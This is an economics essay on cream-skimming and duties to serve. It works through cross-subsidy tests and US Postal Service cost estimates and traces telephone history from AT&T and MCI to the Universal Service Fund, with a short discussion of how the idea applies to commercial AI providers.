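# Cream-skimming and public obligations in commercial AI: lessons from post, telephone and transit

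## What cream-skimming is and how a duty to serve gets paid for

Cream-skimming is the practice of serving only the customers who are cheap to serve or who pay well, and leaving the rest to someone else. For example, a courier is skimming cream if it carries parcels between downtown offices but never delivers to farms. This is a problem because another carrier, usually a public post office, has to deliver to the farms anyway and had been counting on income from the downtown offices to help pay for it.

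Complaints of this kind have a long history in post, telephone and city transit. People now have the same worry about commercial artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies sell chatbots and the models behind them, while schools, hospitals and benefit offices still have a duty to serve everyone. A few terms need defining before we can judge whether the old pattern fits the new business.

A cross-subsidy means charging some customers more than their service costs so that others can pay less than theirs costs. A postage stamp is an example, since its price is the same whether the letter goes across the street or to a mountain village. Brooks, Galle and Maher (2018), in *Cross-Subsidies*, find examples throughout American law. Health insurers, for instance, must charge nearly everyone in a plan the same rate, so healthy young men help to pay for the care of women of childbearing age. Such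 schemes often move money from people who cost less to serve to people who cost more, rather than from rich to poor.

A universal service obligation is a legal duty to offer a defined service to everyone in a territory on set terms, as when a post office must deliver to every address. According to the OECD's *Universal Service Obligations* (2004), the record of a debate among competition officials from mostly rich countries, such a duty must specify a minimum quality, a reasonable price and a class of users. The price matters most, because a provider free to set its own could technically meet the duty by quoting farmers a price that none of them would pay.

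A provider of last resort must serve customers whom no one else will serve. Hospital emergency wards are a familiar example. In the United States, even a private hospital may have to treat an uninsured patient whose life is in danger. The residual obligation is the duty to serve, and the cost of doing so, that the public sector is left with after private firms have chosen their customers. If private buses take over the busy daytime routes, the town still pays for the half-empty last bus at night.

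### A worked example

Suppose a provider has 100 users. Eighty cost $5 each to serve, and twenty, who live far out, cost $30 each. The total cost is $400 plus $600, or $1,000, so a uniform price of $10 breaks even. At that price, each of the eighty pays $5 more than it costs to serve them, and each of the twenty pays $20 less. This six-to-one cost gap is modest compared with real ones. In three cost models for California telephone lines reported by the OECD, lines in the sparsest areas cost between 8 and 23 times as much as those in the densest.

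Now an entrant offers the service for $8, but only to users who are cheap to serve, and forty of them switch. The incumbent loses $400 of revenue but saves only $200 in costs, leaving it $200 short. To break even, it must charge its remaining sixty users $13.33 each, which gives the other forty cheap-to-serve users an even stronger reason to switch.

| | Users left | Cost of serving them | Revenue at $10 | Break-even price |
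|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10.00 |
| Forty cheap users leave | 60 | $800 | $600 | $13.33 |
| All eighty cheap users leave | 20 | $600 | $200 | $30.00 |

In the end, the costly users must pay the full $30. Their service costs no more to provide than it did at the start, but no other users are left to cover part of that cost.

The entrant can profit even if it is less efficient than the incumbent. Suppose it spends $7 on each of the 40 cheap users, where the incumbent spends $5. At a price of $8, it makes $1 per user, or $40 in total. Its customers save $2 each, or $80 in total, and the incumbent is $200 worse off. The net loss is $80, because serving each of the 40 users now takes $2 more in resources.

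Armstrong (2001), in *Access Pricing, Bypass, and Universal Service*, gives the general rule. When the two services are equally good, entry is efficient if the entrant's cost is below the incumbent's cost, but it is profitable whenever the entrant's cost is below the incumbent's price. (If quality differs, the comparison also includes the difference in value to users.) So any firm with a cost between $5 and $10 can profit from serving the cheap users while wasting resources. Conversely, a firm that could serve the costly users for $25 would save $5 a head, but it stays out because the price is only $10.

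Armstrong's remedy is to make every firm, old or new, pay the incumbent's hidden tax. For each cheap user it serves, a firm pays $5, the incumbent's margin, into a fund. For each costly user, it receives $20 from the fund. Eighty contributions of $5 cover twenty payments of $20. The $7 firm now needs $12 to cover its costs and cannot undercut the $10 price. A firm with a cost of $4 needs only $9, so it can enter, which is efficient because its cost is below the incumbent's $5. A firm that can serve costly users for $25 collects $10 from each user and $20 from the fund. Armstrong gives the example of a telephone company with 20 million urban and 10 million rural subscribers, where the fund transfers $1 billion. The fund balances only if the number of users in each group does not change, and Armstrong warns that entrants may avoid the payment by selling a similar but not identical service.

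### Faulhaber's tests

The example gives every user a separate cost. Real providers share depots, cables and sorting offices among all their users, which makes it much less clear who subsidises whom. In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber proposed two tests for this. *Funding Universal Services* (Haller, Jaag and Trinkner, 2019) restates them for postal services.

The incremental-cost test compares the revenue from a service with the amount by which total cost would fall if the provider dropped that service. If the revenue is at least as large, the service receives no cross-subsidy. The stand-alone-cost test compares the revenue with the cost of providing that service and nothing else. If the revenue is no larger, the service's customers are not paying for anyone else. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, from the country's competition regulator, the ACCC, says that the stand-alone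 test finds the source of a cross-subsidy and the incremental test finds its recipient.

The example fails both tests. The costly users pay $200, which is $400 less than the $600 that dropping them would save. The cheap users pay $800, which is $400 more than the $400 it would cost to serve them alone.

The cross-subsidy disappears, with total cost and prices unchanged, if $450 of the $600 booked to the costly users is rent for a depot that the provider would need for the cheap users anyway. Dropping the costly users would then save only $150, less than the $200 they pay. Serving the cheap users alone would cost $850, more than the $800 they pay, and a rival with the same technology could not serve all eighty of them for less than about $10.63 each. So a provider's statement that some users "cost $30" is of little use until one knows which costs the provider would avoid by dropping them.

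Running only one of the tests is also risky. AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, argued that its prices in competitive markets were fair as long as they covered incremental cost. Baseman (1981), in *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets*, gave a counterexample. Two services would each cost 40 if separate firms provided them. A single monopolist spends 50 on shared inputs and 20 on each service, for a total of 90. It can price the contested service just under 40, well above the incremental cost of 20, and keep rivals out. Customers of the protected service then pay at least 50 for something an independent firm would supply for 40.

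Baseman draws on Faulhaber, who treats groups of customers as players who stay in a joint arrangement only if they could not do better by leaving. In the counterexample, the law stops the captive group from leaving. The cross-subsidy here goes to the market where the incumbent has rivals, and the incumbent uses it to shut them out. In a 2001 decision on Deutsche Post, the European Commission required both signs of a cross-subsidy: a service that does not cover its incremental cost, and another that earns more than its stand-alone cost. Thirty years after his original article, Faulhaber (2005) wrote in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that people had often misunderstood and misapplied both tests.

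### Creaming, skimping and dumping

Besides choosing which users to take, a firm can take everyone and treat them differently. In 1998 the health economist Randall Ellis distinguished three strategies that hospitals can use when their patients differ in how ill they are. Creaming is giving mild cases more service than they warrant, to attract them. Skimping is accepting costly cases but giving them worse service. Dumping is refusing or shedding costly cases. Ellis's "creaming" is narrower than cream-skimming in the usual sense, which covers any way of keeping the good customers and leaving the others.

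The hospital's strategy depends on how the insurer pays it. In the model, a hospital that is repaid whatever it spends provides too much service to every patient. A hospital that receives a fixed sum per case creams the mild patients and skimps on the severe ones, and if it dumps some severe patients, it also skimps on the severe patients it keeps. Skimping is probably the hardest of the three for outsiders to detect, because the provider still serves the user. A universal service obligation that fixes the price without precisely defining quality more or less encourages skimping.

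Dumping can continue even where the law forbids it. Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel (2014), in *Creaming and Dumping*, list some methods from earlier research: a hospital claims to lack the facilities for severe cases, or staff persuade unprofitable patients to look elsewhere. Their own model assumes that sorting patients takes work. A salaried public doctor will steer severe cases away only if an hour of steering saves more than an hour of treatment. A doctor who also has a private practice will pick out the mild cases only if that practice is large enough to make it worthwhile. Public doctors also have their own reasons to pass severe patients to private clinics, and the two flows may partly cancel. The model is theoretical and has no new data behind it, but it weakens the common assumption that dumping always runs from private firms to public bodies.

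### When the complaint is only about competition

Incumbents have an incentive to call their rivals cream-skimmers. The OECD secretariat observed that incumbents frequently cite their service duties as grounds for keeping a monopoly, and it called the claim that these services lose money "often dubious". In Germany and Denmark, a telephone company that asked for compensation would have opened the service to bids from other firms, and up to the 2003 debate no company in either country had asked. The British regulator turned down the local companies' claims for a subsidy. It estimated that being the universal provider was likely worth more to them than it cost, through reputation, advertising on call boxes and unprofitable customers who later became profitable.

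The same caution applies to the worked example. If the entrant spent $4 a head instead of $7, entry would lower the total cost of service by $40 and be good on the whole. The incumbent loses $200 in either case, so its loss alone cannot show that entry did harm.

The departing customers aren't doing anything shameful either, since they had been paying double what their service cost. Some may be poor people in crowded districts, while comfortable suburbs collect a subsidy meant for the countryside, a mismatch the OECD secretariat also describes. Once in the market, entrants may also lobby to keep the incumbent's uniform price in force, because that price makes it so profitable to poach the customers who are cheap to serve.

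None of this makes the costly users cheaper to serve. If the duty really loses money and society wants to keep it, someone has to pay the $400 in the example.

### Ways to pay

A duty to serve has traditionally been paid for with monopoly profit. The state bars rivals, and the provider overcharges some users to serve the rest. Noam (1994), in *Beyond liberalization III*, judged this unsustainable once competitors arrive, for the reason the worked example shows. Switzerland keeps a controlled version, in which Swiss Post may assign the net cost of its duty (the difference the duty makes to its profits) to services that can bear higher prices. In simulations by Haller and colleagues, this left users on average about 4 per cent better off than under the usual accounting method, which spreads the cost by volume.

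A levy on firms serves the same purpose as Armstrong's fund and can survive competition, because every firm pays it. In Noam's design, each telephone carrier would owe a flat percentage of its transmission revenue, minus what it pays other carriers, with credit for any universal service it already supports. It is hard to decide which businesses the levy should cover. Noam asked whether a telecommunications tax should apply to computers, software and information services, and mostly preferred to leave them out because deciding which ones to include would never end. The United States later adopted a telephone levy.

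General taxes spread the cost over the most people. Noam considered them the most neutral source of funding, but unrealistic in the budget climate of the time. Which government pays also matters, because local people ask for more service when the national treasury covers the bill. The OECD secretariat says Germany made better use of its transport money after funding for regional lines moved to regional budgets. A government can also tax a substitute for the service, as London does when it charges drivers in the city centre and spends much of the proceeds on buses.

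User vouchers let each user choose which provider receives the subsidy. In the example, each costly user would have a $20 credit to use with any provider, which would make these users worth competing for. Vouchers determine only who receives the subsidy, so a levy or tax must still fund it.

Governments sometimes auction the duty instead, awarding it to whoever will perform it for the smallest subsidy. Norway did this for remote air routes. Some routes needed aircraft with costly modifications for short runways, and the contracts ran for only three years, so newcomers would not buy the planes. The incumbent already had them and could demand a high subsidy.

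### Hidden subsidies and open ones

Unlike the other sources of funding, monopoly profit is hidden from almost everyone. Regulated firms often use profits from some services to keep providing others at a loss, sometimes indefinitely. In *Taxation by Regulation*, Posner (1971) argued that regulators are in effect levying a tax and spending it. Scholars had assumed that regulators either imitate competition or protect firms from it, and neither view explained the loss-making services. Chakravorti and Spiegel list the possible motives on Posner's view: a sense of fairness, a wish for universal service, or the subsidised group's greater political weight.

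If a cross-subsidy is a tax, most public finance economists think it compares badly with other taxes. Brooks and colleagues give the two standard arguments. First, a tax on one service discourages work just as an income tax does, since people work in order to buy things, but it also discourages them from buying that service. Second, the harm a tax does grows faster than its rate, so it is better to take a little from everybody than a lot from a few. In the example, eighty people pay $5 each, where a thousand taxpayers could pay 40 cents each. The OECD secretariat agreed, preferring an explicit transfer wherever entry would bring large benefits. Posner was less sure, writing that it was "not obvious" that higher income taxes would be more efficient.

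Brooks and colleagues think Posner's doubt has considerable merit, for four reasons. A cross-subsidy can tax something that is hard to disguise, such as good health, whereas income is easier to manipulate. People may pay it willingly if joining the pool is the only way to get what they want, which is how American employers' health plans lasted for decades without a mandate. It can also avoid wasting money on people who would have bought the service without help. Finally, a tax that people barely notice changes their behaviour less and is easier to pass.

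These are serious points, but they hold best where the payers stay in the pool. An employee who leaves the company plan gets a worse deal outside, whereas a user in the worked example who is cheap to serve gets a better one. The case for open funding therefore looks much stronger where rivals can enter freely. One large reservation is that if no legislature will vote for the tax, the choice may be between a hidden subsidy and none.

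### When the harm occurs, and where AI differs

Cream-skimming causes the harm in the worked example only when three conditions hold: someone has a duty to serve or must keep a uniform price, entrants can tell cheap users from costly ones, and nobody compensates the provider left with the costly ones. With neither a duty to serve nor a uniform price, the incumbent charges each group its cost. The costly users may still go without, but not because of the entrant. If entrants cannot tell users apart, a firm charging $8 attracts all kinds of users and loses money, because serving them costs $10 on average even if it is as efficient as the incumbent. If the provider is compensated, it can keep meeting its duty after others enter. Entrants can easily tell users apart in post or telephone, where they can estimate most of the cost from an address, but less easily in medicine.

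AI companies have no general duty to serve. They can choose their customers, set their prices, and withdraw a free version when they like. A company may choose to charge everyone the same subscription, but it can drop that policy at any time. The companies themselves therefore don't meet the opening condition, and the question about AI becomes two separate questions.

Whether AI companies leave some people unserved, or serve them worse, is a question of access, and it matters even if no public body loses money. A separate question is whether the companies draw revenue or users away from public services that have a duty to serve, leaving a school system or health service with the costly cases and less money to meet them. Only this would be cream-skimming in the old sense, and it takes different evidence to show. Someone a chatbot company turns away adds to the residual obligation only if a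 public body owes that person the service.

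## The US Postal Service: what a duty to deliver everywhere costs

The United States Postal Service has a legal duty to serve every address in the country, more than 170 million of them, and postage has to cover nearly all of the cost. Each year its regulator, the Postal Regulatory Commission, estimates what the duty costs and how much profit the Postal Service would lose if private firms could compete for its letters.

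### The duty and the two monopolies

Federal law requires the Postal Service to provide "prompt, reliable, and efficient services to patrons in all areas". The Postal Regulatory Commission's *Annual Report to the President & Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) divides this obligation into seven attributes: geographic scope, product range, access (such as post offices), delivery, pricing, service quality and an enforcement mechanism. Congress has defined only some of these precisely. A first-class stamp must cost the same throughout the country. Congress has also required delivery six days a week since 1984, first through yearly spending bills and, since 2022, through permanent law. It has been much vaguer about how many post offices there should be. *USPS financial crisis won’t be solved until Congress defines its service mission* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the regulator told lawmakers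 in June 2026 that the Postal Service's finances would not recover until they settled what its mission is.

Two monopolies help pay for the duty. Under the letter monopoly, only the Postal Service may carry most addressed, paper-based correspondence. Exceptions include letters over 12.5 ounces and catalogues of more than 24 pages. Parcels are open to competition. Under the mailbox monopoly, only the Postal Service may put anything in a customer's mailbox, so a rival that may legally deliver a catalogue must leave it somewhere else.

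Letters still bring in much more than they cost. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, products with little or no competition earned $45.8 billion against $22.5 billion in costs, according to the Postal Regulatory Commission's *FY 2025 ACD Highlights* (2026). The remaining $23.3 billion went towards costs that the Postal Service cannot trace to any one product, including much of the cost of sending a carrier down every street.

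### What each requirement costs

The Postal Regulatory Commission estimated that the duty cost the Postal Service $6.586 billion in fiscal 2024, the latest year with complete data. It calculated the cost of each requirement as how much better off the Postal Service would be under a cheaper alternative.

| Requirement | Cost in fiscal 2024 ($ million) | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Six-day delivery | 3,351 | Five-day delivery to homes |
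| Discounts required by law, such as those for nonprofit publications | 1,217 | Full rates, allowing for lost volume |
| Small post offices | 840 | Rural carriers providing the same services |
| Postal Inspection Service | 593 | No inspection service |
| Newspapers and magazines carried at a loss | 338 | Rates that cover their cost |
| Air freight to remote Alaska | 134 | Ground transport at average cost |
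| Uniform first-class rates | 73 | Discounts for bulk mail handed over near its destination |
| Free post office boxes where there is no home delivery | 39 | No free boxes |
| Total (parts do not add exactly because of rounding) | 6,586 | |

Six-day delivery makes up just over half of the total and costs about 46 times as much as uniform first-class rates. This is surprising, because the single stamp price is the usual example of a postal cross-subsidy. However, the $73 million estimate for uniform rates covers only what the Postal Service could gain by giving discounts to bulk senders who bring their mail closer to its destination. It leaves out what the Postal Service could earn by charging more for a letter to a ranch than for one to an apartment block. Even so, a fuller estimate would have to be dozens of times higher to exceed the cost of six-day delivery.

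Frequent delivery is expensive because a carrier has to cover the whole route however little mail there is. In June, the head of the Postal Service told a Senate committee that the average address received 5.5 pieces a day in fiscal 2007 and 2.4 in fiscal 2025 (Steiner 2026, *Reforming the U.S. Postal Service’s Broken Business Model*). A sixth delivery day now mostly spreads the same mail over more trips.

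By Steiner's count, 84 per cent of city routes lose money, compared with 52 per cent of rural ones. These percentages depend on how the Postal Service divides postage between delivery and the rest of its network, but they don't fit the idea that profitable towns support an unprofitable countryside.

### Small post offices and the postal police

The estimated cost of small post offices depends heavily on the alternative they are compared with. The Postal Regulatory Commission assumes that all offices in the two lowest revenue classes close. The Postal Service would then save $155 million on postmasters, $23 million on the staff who stand in for them and $853 million on clerks, for a total of $1,031 million.

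But the customers would still need a service. Rural carriers would spend $28 million more on selling stamps, accepting parcels and similar work, and $47 million more on delivering to people who used to collect their mail from a box. The Postal Service would also lose $117 million in box rents. These adjustments total $191 million after rounding, which leaves $840 million as the extra cost of keeping a counter and a clerk in each small town instead of serving the town some other way.

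Steiner cites a larger number, saying that 18,000 post offices lose money and cost more than $2.5 billion a year to operate. That figure covers many more offices and is a gross cost. Closing them would save less, because some customers would need a replacement service and some revenue would be lost.

The Postal Inspection Service is the Postal Service's own police force. It enforces more than 200 federal laws and investigates mail fraud, theft and illegal drugs sent by post. It accounts for $593 million of the estimate, or 9 per cent, after subtracting fines and restitution. The Postal Regulatory Commission has counted it as part of the duty since its estimate for fiscal 2018, because it reasons that the Postal Service would not provide it unless the law required it. This is a safety cost of universal service, since a network that accepts mail from anyone will carry some for criminals and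 somebody has to look for it. The $593 million probably overstates the burden, because a private carrier with no public duty would also pay for some security.

Steiner thinks the regulator defines the duty too narrowly. He puts the cost of universal service and other unfunded mandates at $11 billion to $13 billion a year. The regulator's lower estimate is a better guide to the cost of the duty itself, because Steiner's range includes obligations outside universal service and he gave it while asking Congress for help. Both figures are before subtracting what the Postal Service gains from its monopolies.

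### How much the monopolies are worth

The Postal Regulatory Commission estimates the value of the monopolies by simulating cream-skimming. It assumes that Congress has abolished both monopolies and that a rival considers each delivery route separately. The rival can compete only for local and regional mail. Senders already bring this mail close to its destination, so the rival needs no national network of sorting centres and trucks.

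In the main version of the model, the rival charges 10 per cent less than the Postal Service, has costs 10 per cent lower and delivers three days a week. It enters only the routes where its revenue would exceed its costs, and takes all the mail it can compete for on them. In this version, the Postal Service would lose a total of $5.92 billion in profit on those routes for fiscal 2024. In another version, where the rival delivers once a week, abolishing only the mailbox monopoly would cost the Postal Service $0.62 billion.

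The rival can therefore save money by avoiding unprofitable routes and by skipping half the delivery days on profitable ones. The second saving matters because six-day delivery is the most expensive part of the duty. Even a rival that served every address could undercut the Postal Service by delivering less often.

The $5.92 billion estimate is very uncertain. It falls to $0.13 billion with a 20 per cent discount, no cost advantage, six-day delivery and 50 per cent less mail open to competition. It rises to $11.61 billion with no discount, a 30 per cent cost advantage, weekly delivery and 50 per cent more mail open to competition. The Commission regards both extremes as unlikely. It changes all four assumptions together, so readers cannot tell from the range which matters most. The estimate is also biased upwards because the model leaves out customers who would stay with the Postal Service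 out of habit, and downwards because it leaves out the savings a rival could make by choosing neighbouring routes.

In the main version, the monopolies were worth less than the duty cost in every year from fiscal 2020 to 2024. The gap narrowed from about $2.6 billion in 2023 to $0.7 billion in 2024, mostly because the estimated value of the monopolies rose from $3.74 billion to $5.92 billion. The model is sensitive enough that a single year's result calls for caution. On these numbers, monopoly profit covers much of the duty's cost, but not all of it.

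### Parcels and the last mile

Private parcel firms can already choose their routes. They do not need a network that reaches every address because they can pay the Postal Service to cover the last mile, the final trip from a local depot to the customer's door. For years, UPS and FedEx both sold cheaper services in which they carried parcels most of the way and letter carriers delivered them. DHL eCommerce still does this. In May 2026 it signed an exclusive multi-year contract with the Postal Service for last-mile delivery, worth well over $10 billion, according to the U.S. Postal Service's *DHL eCommerce and USPS enter $10 billion-plus, long‑term exclusive agreement* (2026).

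Amazon is the Postal Service's largest customer and also one of its largest competitors. Under its previous contract, Amazon provided about $6 billion a year in revenue and roughly 15 per cent of the Postal Service's packages, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon, USPS Reach Delivery Deal with Fewer Cutbacks than Expected* (2026). That contract ended on September 30, 2026. Talks on a replacement had broken down in December 2025, when the Postal Service announced that it would invite other shippers to bid for access to its last-mile network. Reports suggested that Amazon might withdraw two-thirds of its parcels.

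The two sides settled in April for a much smaller cut. Amazon will keep about 80 per cent of its volume with the Postal Service, or more than a billion packages a year, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Reaches US Postal Service Deal for 1 Billion Packages* (2026). The published volumes don't quite agree, since Retail Insight Network cites an earlier total of 1.7 billion, and 80 per cent of that would be nearly 1.4 billion. The new contract concentrates on rural service, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon, USPS Strike New Agreement on Package Deliveries*. FreightWaves' *Amazon signs new delivery deal with Postal Service at 20% less volume* reports complaints from postal workers that Amazon also tends to hand over heavy packages that take up van space.

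Amazon pays for the deliveries it hands over, although the arrangement looks like cream-skimming. The carrier already has to drive the rural route six days a week, so one more parcel may add little to the cost. If Amazon's price covers that extra cost, the contract helps to support the route. The damage comes from the city parcels that Amazon delivers itself, which would otherwise have helped to cover the shared costs of the network. The contract's prices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover the cost of delivering the rural and heavy parcels.

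The division between town and country may not last. Amazon said in 2025 that it would spend more than $4 billion on rural delivery by the end of 2026. *Amazon projects reduced reliance on USPS, UPS for delivery* (Garland, 2026) describes an internal forecast that the company will deliver over 86 per cent of its own American packages next year. Amazon calls the forecast preliminary. If it proves right, the Postal Service will lose rural parcels as well but still have to drive the routes.

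### How much of the loss comes from skimming

The Postal Service lost $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, down from $9 billion the year before (Sanders 2026, *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery*). Steiner warned in November of "drastic changes in the number of post offices" unless Congress acts. He wants Congress either to lift the retirement mandates or to provide more money. The Postal Service has already borrowed up to its $15 billion limit, and in the meantime he has asked to raise the limit to $34.5 billion.

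Retirement costs account for most of the loss. In fiscal 2025 the Postal Service lost about $9 billion, including $2.7 billion on its operations, according to the Postal Regulatory Commission's *PRC Releases Report Analyzing USPS Financial Condition* (2026). Most of the rest was catch-up payments for pensions and other costs that managers cannot change from year to year. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *The OIG's Oversight of the U.S. Postal Service's Delivering for America Plan* (2026) attributes a similar share of the $30.8 billion lost between fiscal 2021 and 2025, 68.6 per cent, to such costs.

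The pattern continued in fiscal 2026. The Postal Service publishes a "controllable" result that leaves these costs out. By that measure, it made $350 million in the first quarter (U.S. Postal Service, February 2026) and lost $1.0 billion in the third (U.S. Postal Service, August 2026). Its full losses for those quarters were $1.3 billion and $2.5 billion, according to Morton's *USPS Posts $2.5B Q3 Loss as Revenue Rises, Liquidity Crisis Persists*.

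Falling letter volume is probably the main reason the operations themselves lose money. Americans sent 213 billion pieces of mail in 2006 and send about 109 billion now. Steiner told senators that the missing pieces would be worth $81 billion at today's stamp price, but this exaggerates the loss, because the average piece brings in only about 40 cents. Mail revenue fell by $16.5 billion between fiscal 2007 and 2025, before allowing for inflation. Email and online billing caused much of this decline. Like a skimming rival, they leave the Postal Service with fewer letters to share the cost of each route, but they did not selectively take mail from the addresses that are cheap to serve.

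Price caps matter too, although it is hard to say how much. The regulator limits most letter price increases to inflation plus some extra allowances. Steiner argues that raising the stamp from 78 cents to between 90 and 95 cents would largely eliminate the controllable loss. That may be optimistic, since some customers would leave. The USPS Office of Inspector General found that letter rates rose by about 50 per cent over five years while volume fell by about 16 per cent. Revenue from these products still grew by 9.1 per cent, so the increases have more than offset the lost volume so far.

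Skimming explains only a small part of the current loss. The letter monopoly still keeps rivals away from most letters, so skimming can occur mainly in parcels. Over the same five years, annual revenue from parcels and other competitive products fell by just 1.3 per cent, or roughly half a billion dollars. Amazon's cut cannot have caused the fiscal 2026 loss, because the old contract ran until the last day of that fiscal year. It could hurt in fiscal 2027, when a fifth of Amazon's $6 billion would be $1.2 billion in revenue, though the Postal Service would also save the cost of delivering those parcels. These figures exclude the parcels that the Postal Service might have gained if Amazon had never built its own network, which could be a large number.

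Paying the Postal Service for its duty would not eliminate its losses. It lost about $9.5 billion in fiscal 2024. The regulator estimates that the duty cost $6.6 billion that year. If Congress had covered all of that, the Postal Service would still have lost about $2.9 billion.

### Slower mail and smaller duties

The Postal Service has stayed solvent partly by not paying its pension bills. According to Steiner, it had missed nearly $31 billion in payments by the end of fiscal 2025. Skipping further contributions has helped postpone the date it runs out of cash from 2027 to at least 2031 (Wang, 2026, *Postal Service says its cash crisis is delayed until at least 2031*).

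The Postal Service has also cut the quality of its service. Post offices more than 50 miles from a regional sorting centre now typically get one truck a day instead of several, which can delay outgoing mail by a day. Steiner points out that only 6 per cent of letter-type mail has become slower, while 11 per cent has become faster. But the slower mail comes disproportionately from rural areas, so the public provider is skimping on service to the people its duty is supposed to protect.

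In a letter about the borrowing request, thirteen members of the Congressional Postal Service Caucus (2026) asked how much of the money would go to further changes of this kind. The Postal Service originally expected the new truck schedule to save about $650 million a year. Its inspector general has since found that the agency never set long-term savings targets or properly tracked the results.

Britain has reduced the duty openly. In July 2025 its regulator, Ofcom, allowed Royal Mail to deliver second-class letters every other weekday and to stop delivering them on Saturdays. First-class letters kept their six-day service, and both classes kept a uniform national price. Ofcom expected the change to save between £250 million and £425 million a year. Judging by the American estimates, the uniform price Britain kept probably costs less to maintain than the delivery frequency it reduced. Stamps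 also cost much more in Britain, at $2.50 compared with 78 cents in the United States in Steiner's comparison, which adjusts for purchasing power.

Denmark went further and ended its general universal service obligation with a law that took effect in 2024. The state-owned carrier, PostNord, delivered its last letter in Denmark at the end of 2025. By then, Danish letter volume had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2000, compared with a fall of about half in the United States since 2006. A private company, Dao, now carries letters throughout Denmark.

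## US telephone service: from hidden cross-subsidies to a levy

American telephone service once relied on a near-monopoly, AT&T, and on cross-subsidies between its customers, much as the post still does. Competitors began to enter the profitable part of the market in 1969. Since 1997 an open levy on telephone companies has helped pay for universal service, but the revenue it applies to is shrinking, and its rate has passed 40 per cent.

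### How long-distance calls came to support local ones

"Universal service" began as a slogan for a single network. After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies set up telephone exchanges, and by 1907 they had nearly half the country's telephones. Subscribers to one company often could not call subscribers to another, so some shops kept two telephones. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, campaigned for "one system, one policy, universal service", by which he meant that everyone should be able to reach everyone else through AT&T. The communications scholar Milton Mueller argued in *Universal Service* (1997) that people only much later read into Vail's phrase the promise of a cheap telephone in every home.

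The cross-subsidy grew out of the cost of the wire from a house to the local exchange, which carries both local and long-distance calls and costs about the same however many calls people make. Regulators assigned more and more of this cost to long-distance service. By the early 1980s, interstate calls made up about 8 per cent of the use of local lines, but charges for them covered about 26 per cent of the lines' cost. State regulators also let companies charge businesses more than households and kept rural prices close to urban ones.

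Whether this was strictly a cross-subsidy depends on how one treats the cost of the wire to each house. Under Faulhaber's incremental-cost test, local calls may have covered their cost, because dropping them would save little while the household still needed the wire for long-distance calls. The economist Alfred Kahn argued that the connection is a service in its own right, since connecting a household costs money even if it never makes a call. Many households paid less for the connection than it cost, and long-distance callers made up much of the difference. Kahn's view seems better for rural lines, where a long wire may serve a single house.

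### MCI and the busy routes

In 1963 a small company called Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, for permission to build a chain of radio towers between Chicago and St. Louis. MCI planned to serve mostly small businesses, leasing them private lines, which are permanent links between a customer's own offices.

AT&T priced private lines by distance, at the same rate per mile nationwide. But a busy route costs less per line than a quiet one, because more lines share the same towers and cables. AT&T therefore accused MCI of cream-skimming the busy routes, and said this would force it to give up its national price or charge everyone else more. MCI answered that it was selling something new, with cheaper lines that came in smaller sizes and that customers could share. It therefore expected many of its customers to be firms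 that AT&T had never served.

The FCC approved the application in 1969 by four votes to three, judging that AT&T would lose little. In 1971 it opened the private-line market to new firms generally and said AT&T could cut prices on routes where it faced competition. AT&T did so in 1974, charging one rate on busy routes and a higher one on the rest. The FCC rejected the new rates in 1976 because AT&T had not shown that its costs justified them.

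The complaint was stronger for ordinary long-distance calls, which carried most of the subsidy. In the mid-1970s MCI launched Execunet, which let customers dial a local number, enter a code and then call another city. The FCC ordered MCI to stop, but a federal appeals court overruled it in 1977. MCI paid ordinary business rates for its local connections, so it contributed far less than AT&T did to the cost of local lines. It could therefore undercut AT&T even if it was less efficient, the problem Armstrong's fund is meant to solve. Under an agreement that took effect in 1979, MCI and similar firms began to pay about 35 per cent of what AT&T paid, with the percentage rising as they grew. Some discount was reasonable, since their customers had to dial about a dozen extra digits and often got a poorer line.

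AT&T also obstructed its rival MCI, which sued in 1974. In 1980 a jury found that AT&T had broken antitrust law. An appeals court later threw out the $1.8 billion in damages but agreed that AT&T had unlawfully refused MCI local connections. AT&T had a genuine complaint about the subsidy, but it was also using its control of the local network to keep competitors out.

### The break-up and what happened to subscription

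The Justice Department brought its own antitrust case against AT&T in 1974. To settle it, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984, and kept the long-distance business. Long-distance companies then paid the local companies for each minute of calling, which preserved part of the old subsidy. The FCC moved another part onto households through a fixed monthly charge, which began at $1 in 1985 and reached $3.50 in 1989.

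AT&T had been right about the direction of prices. Between 1984 and 1989, interstate calls became nearly a third cheaper, while the price of local service rose by more than 40 per cent, about twice as fast as prices in general. Yet the share of households with a telephone went up, from about 91 per cent in late 1983 to about 94 per cent ten years later.

In a 1993 article on the break-up, the economists Jerry Hausman, Timothy Tardiff and Alexander Belinfante estimated that cheaper long-distance calls attracted more households than the higher monthly charge drove away, because people subscribe partly to make those calls. Rising incomes probably helped too, as did Lifeline, a discount for poor households that the FCC introduced in 1985. The country also kept separate support for expensive rural lines. A large hidden subsidy can therefore shrink without people losing service, but this period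 is not evidence of what would happen if all support ended.

### Section 254 and the fund

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local service to competition, which made it much harder to hide subsidies in prices. Section 254 of the law called for open payments instead. It directs the FCC to set up "specific, predictable and sufficient" support for universal service, which it defines as "an evolving level of telecommunications services". In deciding what that level should include, the FCC considers, among other things, whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, and whether most households already buy it.

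The result was the Universal Service Fund. The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a nonprofit the FCC created in 1997, collects the money and pays it out through four programmes. The federal appeals court opinion *Consumers' Research versus Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026) describes what each one does. The spending figures come from Broadband Breakfast's *USF Spent $8.4 billion in 2025*.

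| Programme | What it pays for | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Networks in rural and other expensive areas, at prices comparable to urban ones | $4.55 billion |
| E-Rate | Discounts for schools and libraries, larger in poor or rural areas | $2.38 billion |
| Lifeline | Usually $9.25 a month off the bills of low-income customers | $923 million |
| Rural Health Care | Connections for rural clinics and hospitals at roughly urban rates | $601 million |

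More than half of the money is therefore distributed according to the cost of serving a place, and only about a ninth goes directly to people because they are poor.

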